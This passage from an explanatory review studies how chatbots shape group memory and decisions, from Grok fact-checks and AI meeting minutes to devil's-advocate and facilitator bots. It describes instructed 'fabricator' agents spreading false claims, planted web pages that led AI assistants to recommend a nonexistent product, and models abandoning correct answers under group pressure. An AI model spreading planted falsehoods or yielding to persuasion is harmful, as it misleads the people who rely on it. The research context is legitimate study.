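X has a slower way to check posts, called Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and X displays a note once volunteers who usually rate notes differently agree that it is helpful. Only 4.9% of the posts that people asked Grok about received a note, and X displayed fewer than one in five of the notes written. Someone had already asked Grok about 85.7% of the posts that got a displayed note. Grok usually answered within three minutes, whereas the first displayed note typically appeared 21 hours after the post. Posts with more requests to Grok were not significantly more likely to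 get a displayed note, so the volunteers did not seem to be reacting to Grok.

For many accurate posts, Grok may provide the only public check. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 verification requests from January and February 2026. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it called 51.4% true. X's rules prevent the display of notes confirming that a post is accurate, although volunteers had written 2,981 such notes on posts in the study.

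Grok's answers often gave readers little evidence to pass on. 30.4% named or linked to a source, 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence. Someone who repeats "Grok checked it, and reports confirm it" cannot say which reports. Another reader may count Grok and the reports as separate sources, although Grok may have relied on a single article or on other posts on X.

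The accuracy of these answers is hard to judge. Wack and Warren cite research by Renault and colleagues, in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). Many of the posts must therefore have been hard to rate.

None of this shows whether Grok changed what anyone believed. The researchers did not know what people thought before they asked or after they read the answer. Some people who write "is this true?" are mocking the post, and in Wack and Warren's data a language model classed 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or as not containing a question. Counting views does not help much, since people can see a reply without reading or believing it. To measure a change in belief, researchers would have to show the answer to a random subset of people and question everyone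 before and after.

### When a chatbot writes the minutes

People go back to meeting minutes to settle disputes, whereas a reply on X may disappear among hundreds of others. If a team receives minutes and nobody objects, its members will usually treat them as the accepted account, even if most have not read them closely. The minutes can then define what the group believes before anyone has compared them with what individual members remember.

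An AI note-taker usually turns speech into text, labels the speakers, and then uses a language model to summarize the transcript. Each stage can introduce errors. The software might transcribe "we could do June" as "we should do June", or credit the remark to the wrong person. The language model might then shorten "June, if the client agrees" to "June". Colleagues can correct the first two errors if they keep the recording. The missing condition is harder to catch because someone has to remember that there was one before they will look for it.

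Human secretaries make such mistakes too, but they were at the meeting and can explain what they meant. A chatbot with a full recording, though, may preserve remarks that a secretary missed or chose to leave out. Which is more accurate overall is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for dates, reasons and disagreements.

No published study seems to have followed real meetings from the recording to the AI-written minutes and then to what attendees remembered weeks later. In Owolabi's tests of group memory, several systems let a consensus overwrite dissent, which suggests one kind of error to look for. Parisi and colleagues' experiment suggests that even accurate live summaries can affect decisions. Neither study measured the accuracy of finished minutes or their effect on memory.

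A suitable study would compare meetings with AI minutes, human minutes and no minutes. People who had not attended could use the recordings to list each meeting's decisions, open questions and who disagreed. The researchers could then count the errors in each set of minutes and later test the attendees individually, asking whether they remembered each detail from the meeting or from reading about it.

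Accurate minutes should help people remember what they contain, much as re-exposure does in joint recall. The effect of errors is less certain, because the misleading summary that Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested may not have caused false memories. Minutes may have more influence than that summary, because people read them after a longer delay and often have nothing else to check. If the third colleague says in July that the team had meant to ask the client, the others will probably trust the minutes instead.

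### The loop among AI agents

Researchers have used groups made only of AI agents to model the last step, in which a chatbot finds a stored claim and repeats it. These experiments can show how such a loop works in software, but not how often people would accept the claims.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, gave agents a simulated web, private memories and a way to send messages. Some agents, called fabricators, had instructions to promote a false claim, while the others had to judge it for themselves. In each round, an agent searched the web, read its neighbors' messages, decided whether to accept the claim, and saved a summary of what it had learned to its memory. An agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it, which other agents could find when they searched for evidence.

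The researchers tested ten models with 540 made-up claims, and agents accepted up to 96.0% of the claims in some tests. When the fabricators stopped posting, acceptance hardly fell, because their articles and the other agents' memories remained. Targeted corrections worked better than general precautions and reduced acceptance from 84.4% to 27.8% in one comparison, but neither removed the false beliefs completely.

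Acceptance of the claims stayed high even when the researchers prevented the uninstructed agents from publishing anything. The fabricators' articles and messages, together with the agents' own memories, were apparently enough. If this carries over to a workplace, correcting the designer and the latecomer would do little good while the minutes still listed June.

The fabricators also posted deliberately and repeatedly, while the chatbot in the March dispute made one guess. But even a few planted pages can mislead a chatbot that relies on search. Yu and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation in which paid services posted many articles online about a nonexistent smart wristband, and several AI assistants later recommended it.

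A test in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* more closely resembles the use of meeting minutes. An agent first answered a question alone, then read a discussion in which other agents supported a wrong answer. It answered again either immediately or later, when it had only a summary of the discussion. The table shows how often four of the thirteen models abandoned a correct first answer.

| Model | Immediately after the discussion | Later, from the summary |
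|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.3% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 85.1% |

Twelve of the thirteen models did better with the summary than in the discussion itself, perhaps because a short summary is less persuasive than several agents arguing for the same answer. The other, the small Llama model, did much worse. Most models still abandoned many correct answers when given the summary, though newer models may be better at keeping them.

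However, better models may not solve the problem for a team's own records. The models in this test could have learned the answers in training, so an agent could ignore the summary and rely on that knowledge. A chatbot asked about the March meeting has no such knowledge. If the only document it can find lists June, even a very capable model has little basis for giving another answer, unless the document also shows where the date came from.

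## Designs meant to keep a group's memory accurate and varied

A project plan can show where a date came from only if whoever entered it also recorded the source. By then, the colleagues may already have read the chatbot's reply without first recalling the meeting, and the third colleague may have let the matter drop. Researchers have proposed remedies for each of these stages, but few have tested how these affect what a whole group remembers. Most of the evidence therefore comes from group decisions and discussions or from people working alone.

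### Before anyone asks the chatbot

The simplest remedy is for everyone to write down what they remember before they consult the chatbot or each other. They also note whether they saw it, heard it from someone or worked it out, and how sure they are. The software hides these notes until it has all of them, then shows them together. This should keep members from disrupting one another's recall or picking up one another's mistakes. If the notes agree, that is also stronger evidence than several members repeating the same chatbot reply.

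Good evidence supports part of the case for writing memories down before consulting a chatbot, since people who recall alone usually remember more in total than the same number of people recalling together. But no published experiment seems to have compared groups that wrote before consulting a chatbot with groups that consulted it straight away. Writing first also doesn't stop people from deferring to the chatbot later. In the experiment with sad and happy faces, participants gave their own judgment first and still often switched when the AI disagreed. The researchers could count those switches because they had the first judgments, and a team with written notes could do the same.

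Notes that people write alone will contain mistakes that a conversation would have filtered out, as the students' pooled solo lists did in Wei and colleagues' study, so the group still has to compare the notes. People may also defend a position once they have written it down. Asking for details ("What did anyone say about June?") therefore seems safer than asking for a verdict ("Did we move the launch?").

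The best time to write is soon after the event. The witnesses who answered ChatCharlie's questions within minutes remembered far more a week later than those who were not questioned early. Four people writing for five minutes each use twenty minutes of working time, which is reasonable for a question about a launch date but not for most of what people ask a chatbot.

### Asking first and answering late

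Once the conversation starts, a chatbot can ask questions before it answers any. *Remini* describes a five-phase script in which the chatbot builds rapport, asks two people to tell the story of a happy memory they share, draws out details, invites them to reflect, and summarizes. In the study of 24 pairs, people gave more detailed accounts with this script than with a chatbot that offered only simple memory prompts. But more detailed accounts aren't necessarily more accurate. Asking for detail can lead people to guess, as may have happened with the witness who added black pants, and the guided witness prompt did not measurably improve memory. A better reason to ask open questions is that they don't suggest false details.

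A chatbot could also withhold its answer until the members have finished recalling. This is meant to reduce both the disruption of recall and the influence of early speakers, which was considerable in the studies of social networks. Nobody appears to have tested this in a group recall task. Researchers could post the same reply either before or after ten minutes of discussion, then test each member alone. However, a group might settle on a wrong version while accurate meeting minutes go unread, so a delay makes most sense when the members probably know things that the documents leave out.

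When the chatbot does answer, it can mark how reliable each statement is. Confidence labels are a weak way to do this. The likelihood labels in Allan and colleagues' experiment swayed people even though they were uninformative, and the robot's warnings about its own words did not prevent false memories. Labels that name a source may work better because people can check the source. If the reply about June had been labeled "based on two messages in this thread", the colleagues could have seen that it was only repeating those messages. If the chatbot has no source, saying so would do less harm than guessing with a warning.

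### Several answers side by side

Some people put the same question to two or three chatbots and compare the answers, hoping to catch mistakes and avoid relying too much on one source. Small panels of AIs have helped individuals make decisions, but researchers do not seem to have tested this comparison on groups trying to remember something.

Using several models would probably achieve little in the March dispute. Three models that read the same thread would all find two people who remember June, and their agreement might convince the colleagues that three independent sources had confirmed the date. Separating the sources would be more useful, with one answer based only on the minutes and another only on the thread. If the answers differed, someone would know to look further. But the members would have more to read, and a wrong answer would get as much space as a right one.

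### Adding what nobody has said

A discussion can also lack an argument because none of its members has thought of it. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, built a program called ArgumentBot to supply such arguments. They first asked 66 European experts from politics, universities and civil society about the use of AI in healthcare, and compiled a list of distinct arguments from their answers. Groups of four or five people then debated the subject in a chat room for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the conversation with the list, picked a missing argument at random, and posted it with a short explanation. One message began "Have you considered reliability?" The bot did not ask anyone to respond.

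Two experiments included 1,786 and 2,611 people. The researchers always called the bot Alex but varied whether its name carried a label.

| Average number of distinct arguments per group | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| "Alex" | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| "Alex (Moderator)" | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| "Alex (AI Participant)" | not tested | 16.4 |
| "Alex (AI Moderator)" | not tested | 16.6 |

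Not counting the bot's own messages, groups with a moderator bot raised 8–13% more arguments than groups without one. Telling people that the bot was an AI made no significant difference, so a team can be open about such a bot without losing the benefit. The bot's role mattered more than disclosure. In the second experiment, only the moderator versions reliably increased the number of arguments each person raised.

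The bot supplied three arguments, and the groups gained between 0.8 and 2.0 arguments on average. The bot took its arguments from the same list the researchers used for counting, so a participant who merely repeated one would have raised the score. Vuk and colleagues acknowledge that people may have adopted the bot's arguments, thought of new ones because of it, or both. The experiments did not measure whether anyone reached a better conclusion. If many groups used the same list, each might hear a wider range of arguments while the groups became more alike.

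In the second experiment, people with a bot felt that members had a less equal chance to contribute, although the balance of comments had not changed. In most versions, they also rated the discussion as less representative of different views. The researchers suggest that ten minutes was too short and that the bot's arguments did not always fit the discussion.

Xia, Wang and colleagues, in *Consensus or Diversity?*, built a chatbot that argued for a point of view missing from a group's discussion. They wanted to reduce group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme by talking to each other. They sorted more than 12,000 people's answers to a Dutch survey on climate policy into types, and a language model wrote a profile of each type. During a discussion, the chatbot compared the conversation with the profiles and chose the one that seemed most clearly missing.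 It worked out what such a person would object to and searched a set of documents for evidence. It then posted a card describing the missing person and argued that person's case. For comparison, a second chatbot summarized the members' common ground and suggested compromises.

Sixteen master's students, in four groups, discussed compulsory energy improvements to homes and the expansion of offshore wind power. Each group used a common-ground chatbot for one topic and a missing-perspective chatbot for the other. Each 15-minute discussion had five rounds of two and a half minutes, each followed by a half-minute pause for the chatbot's message. With the common-ground chatbot, the average opinion in two of the four groups moved further in the direction the group already leaned. With the missing-perspective chatbot, most groups became more moderate. Students found the missing-perspective chatbot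 better at bringing in new arguments, but it did not increase their respect or empathy for other opinions.

Xia and colleagues call these results descriptive, which is fair with only four groups. Every group had a chatbot, so the difference might come from the common-ground chatbot pushing groups outward rather than the other chatbot pulling them in. The groups' starting opinions also differed between the two conditions.

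Moderation is also a doubtful goal when a question has a right answer. If the March minutes clearly recorded a move to June, a chatbot that argued the opposite just because nobody else had would create false balance. Bots like these seem better suited to questions about what a team should do next. When a team asks what happened, they should raise only possibilities that fit the evidence.

### Disagreeing on purpose

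A devil's advocate argues against what a group is inclined to believe. A person assigned this role often lacks conviction and may annoy the others, so Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave it to GPT-3.5. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* reports their experiment, which started research on such chatbots and involved 350 people in 120 groups of up to three.

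Each group judged whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members read a defendant's profile and made a prediction alone. They then saw the prediction of a statistical model called RiskComp, discussed the case, and predicted again. The majority's prediction became the group's decision. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few previous crimes out of RiskComp's training data. In the experiment, its accuracy was 37.5% for such defendants and 62.5% for the others.

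Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, the devil's advocate challenged either RiskComp's prediction or the members' initial majority view. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout. The version that took part throughout first checked whether a new message analyzed the case, then whether the message supported the view being challenged. It objected only if both were true.

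Only the version that kept arguing against RiskComp significantly improved the groups' decisions, by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047). For yes-or-no decisions, that is an improvement of roughly seven percentage points at most. With four versions to compare, a result so close to the usual threshold could easily be luck. Most of the gain came from decisions about the kinds of defendants that RiskComp had been trained on, and none of the versions reliably reduced the groups' reliance on RiskComp's wrong predictions. Challenging the majority made no significant difference.

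The successful version was also the least pleasant. Groups that had it wrote about 198 more words than groups without an advocate. Their members rated their own performance lower than members in any other condition did, and found their teammates' information less useful (3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4). The advocate sometimes repeated itself, and one participant proposed to "Let the devil dance by its own". Participants in every condition first made a prediction alone, so the experiment cannot show whether that step helped.

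The result gives groups that consult a chatbot a tentative reason to direct objections at the chatbot's answer rather than at the members. Objecting to the majority may still help someone who is outnumbered. In an interview for *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group whose chatbot objected to the majority said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another thought the group might as well save its energy if the decision came out the same anyway.

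Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways a chatbot could help a group member who disagrees with more powerful members in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They formed 24 groups, each with three "seniors" who favored a safe option and one "junior" who favored a bold one. The seniors could later decide whether the junior deserved a bonus. Each group made one decision without the chatbot and one with it. In half the groups, the chatbot raised its own counterarguments every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also privately send the chatbot an objection, which it reworded and posted as its own.

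Juniors were more satisfied with the decision when the chatbot raised its own counterarguments. When it presented their objections as its own, their sense of psychological safety was 3.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 4.3 for juniors without a chatbot. The seniors tended to ignore the disguised objections because they seemed to come from a machine, and the juniors saw this. About 80% of all decisions matched the seniors' preference. Only 12 juniors tried each version, and neither option was objectively correct, so the experiment provides little evidence about accuracy. The results suggest that hiding who holds a view can reduce the view's influence without making that person feel safer.

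The most encouraging result comes from combining techniques. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose among candidates for a faculty job. All members received the same four facts about each candidate, and each of six other facts went to only one member. After each new message, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarize the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or play devil's advocate against an early consensus. If the highest score exceeded 70 out of 100, GPT-5 wrote that message, but the software discarded it if someone had spoken in the meantime. The chatbot did not know which candidate was best.

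Of the groups with the chatbot, 56.5% chose the best candidate unanimously, compared with 32.6% of those without it. The chatbot groups' figure was the same whether the chatbot addressed the whole group or messaged each member privately. Groups whose chatbot addressed everyone also mentioned more of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, 2.3 compared with 1.7.

This is a much better outcome than in the experiment with the three cities, where a facilitator drew out facts but did not improve decisions. The task may explain some of the difference, because here each member's facts pointed to a different candidate and the group did not start with a shared wrong favorite. The scoring also matters because Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the chatbot were far more likely to vote unanimously. Without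 the chatbot, some of them might have had a correct majority of two to one, which would not have counted. Since most groups received both summaries and objections, the experiment cannot show how much the objections contributed.

### Keeping a record that people can question

After a discussion, a group can keep each member's original account beneath any summary, attach a source to every claim, and record who disagreed. These steps are meant to prevent the group from losing track of where claims came from, which allowed a guess to reappear as a citation in the June launch case.

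Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2025) built CHOIR, a Slack chatbot that does some of this for university research labs. When someone asks a question, CHOIR searches the lab's documents and answers with links to the passages it used. If the documents don't cover the question, it says so and shows any related passages it found. The person can then share the exchange with colleagues, by name or anonymously. If the discussion produces something worth keeping, anyone can mention CHOIR, which drafts an addition to the documents. The lab's director receives the draft with the contributor's name and a link to the conversation, and can edit, approve or reject it.

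Eighteen students and four directors, one of whom was an author of the study, used CHOIR in four labs for a month in the summer of 2025. Members asked 107 questions, and CHOIR answered 45 of them (42%) from the documents. Refusing is the right response when the documents don't contain the answer, so this is not necessarily a poor result. In the March dispute, a refusal would have been better than the reply the colleagues got. Directors updated the documents 38 times, 11 of them through CHOIR and the rest by editing the files directly.

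Each refusal meant that something was missing from the documents, but usually only the person who had asked found out. Students shared 11 of their 95 questions, six of them anonymously, partly because they feared looking ignorant. Two directors wondered whether anyone was using CHOIR. In one lab the students asked their questions publicly, and its director made half of all the updates. A student in another lab suggested sending directors a weekly summary of questions without names. Bea might then have learned that somebody was asking about the boxes.

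Students also hesitated to add to the documents. Some were unsure whether they were right, and one worried that a wrong answer would stay there forever and "mislead all the students." The study had no comparison group and did not test whether anyone's memory or the lab's shared beliefs became more accurate. It shows that people will use a chatbot that cites its sources and indicates when information is missing, and that they need encouragement to add that information.

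The system described in *SEAM* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stores members' original posts and writes wiki pages that summarize them, with citations that let members trace each claim to the posts behind it. Members can comment on the pages, and a program uses the comments when it periodically merges and revises the pages. The system also saves conclusions it reaches while composing replies, so its own inferences can become part of the record. Over two weeks, 46 people who worked on the same campus contributed 345 posts, from which the system wrote 246 pages. The study explored what people would do with such a memory and did not test its accuracy.

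Attribution depends on software that can tell people apart, and Owolabi's experiments showed that filing facts under the right person helps a good deal. After reviewing assistants designed for one user, Chen and colleagues likewise argue that an assistant should keep each person's information separate throughout a conversation. If members don't want their names on a disputed point, the record could attribute it to "one attendee, from memory", so later readers know how much evidence there is without learning who said it.

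A good record also makes wrong claims easier to correct. Specific corrections have worked better than general warnings or precautions, both with individuals and in simulations with AI agents. A team that has recorded where its claims came from can find the documents that copied a mistaken claim and tell their readers exactly what was wrong. Marking the old entry as withdrawn seems better than deleting it, because someone who remembers reading "June" can then find out why it changed.

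### The March meeting again

Suppose the four colleagues' chatbot combines these parts in one procedure. When someone asks what the team decided in March, the chatbot, instead of answering, asks all four to spend a few minutes privately writing down what they remember. Two write that the team chose June. The third writes that they agreed to ask the client about June. The latecomer writes "I missed that part", so the others cannot later mistake the latecomer for another witness.

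The chatbot posts the four accounts unedited and asks, "What was supposed to happen next?" One of the two who remembered June now recalls that somebody was going to email the client. When the four have nothing more to add, the chatbot searches the files it can open. It reports that it found no minutes and has no other evidence about the decision. It then suggests that the team may have chosen June provisionally and agreed to check with the client. Nobody has mentioned this, and the chatbot labels it as a possibility.

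The colleagues still do not know what they decided, but they can see that looking for the email or asking the client will help more than further argument. They enter this in the project plan: "June, provisional. Two attendees remember choosing it; one remembers agreeing to ask the client first. No minutes found. Client to confirm by Friday." When the new manager asks about the launch a few weeks later, the chatbot can quote the whole entry.

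The procedure might take the four of them fifteen minutes, or an hour of working time in total. Nobody has tested it as a whole. A group that used it for every small question would soon stop bothering, so it makes sense for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences and there are few written records.

The table shows how far researchers have tested each design. "Groups" means that people in the study worked together, even if the study did not measure memory.

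| Tested on | Design | Mechanism it targets | Strength of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | Adding missing arguments | Narrow discussion | Good for variety (two large experiments); none for accuracy | Discussion feels less representative |
| Groups | Voicing a missing perspective | Drift toward extremes | Very weak (16 students) | False balance on questions of fact |
| Groups | Challenging an AI's advice | Overreliance on one source | Weak (one borderline result) | Longer, less pleasant discussion |
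| Groups | Combining summaries, nudges and dissent | Unshared facts, early agreement | Moderate (one experiment; parts not separated) | More messages to read |
| Groups | Posting a member's objection as the chatbot's | Fear of speaking up | Weak, and suggests harm | Lower psychological safety |
| Groups | Cited answers, refusals and approved updates | Lost provenance | Descriptive (four labs, no comparison) | Upkeep; private questions hide gaps |
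| Groups | Raw posts kept beneath a summary | Lost detail and provenance | Exploratory (two weeks of use) | The system's inferences enter the record |
| Individuals | Neutral questions soon after the event | Forgetting, planted details | Moderate (one experiment) | A few minutes per person |
| Individuals | Several AIs side by side | Overreliance on one source | Moderate for small panels | Shared errors look like confirmation |
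| Individuals | Confidence labels | Accepting guesses as facts | Weak; labels sway people even when uninformative | False reassurance |
| Individuals | Specific correction after exposure | Social contagion | Good on average, but results vary | Finding everyone who saw the claim |
| Untested with a chatbot | Writing before consulting it | Disrupted recall, contagion, copying | Indirect support from solo recall | Time; more individual errors to sort out |
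| Untested | Delaying the chatbot's answer | Disrupted recall, early influence | None | Group may settle before seeing good evidence |
| Untested | Labeling sources and recording dissent | Lost provenance, false consensus | None for effects on memory | Longer records; exposure of dissenters |
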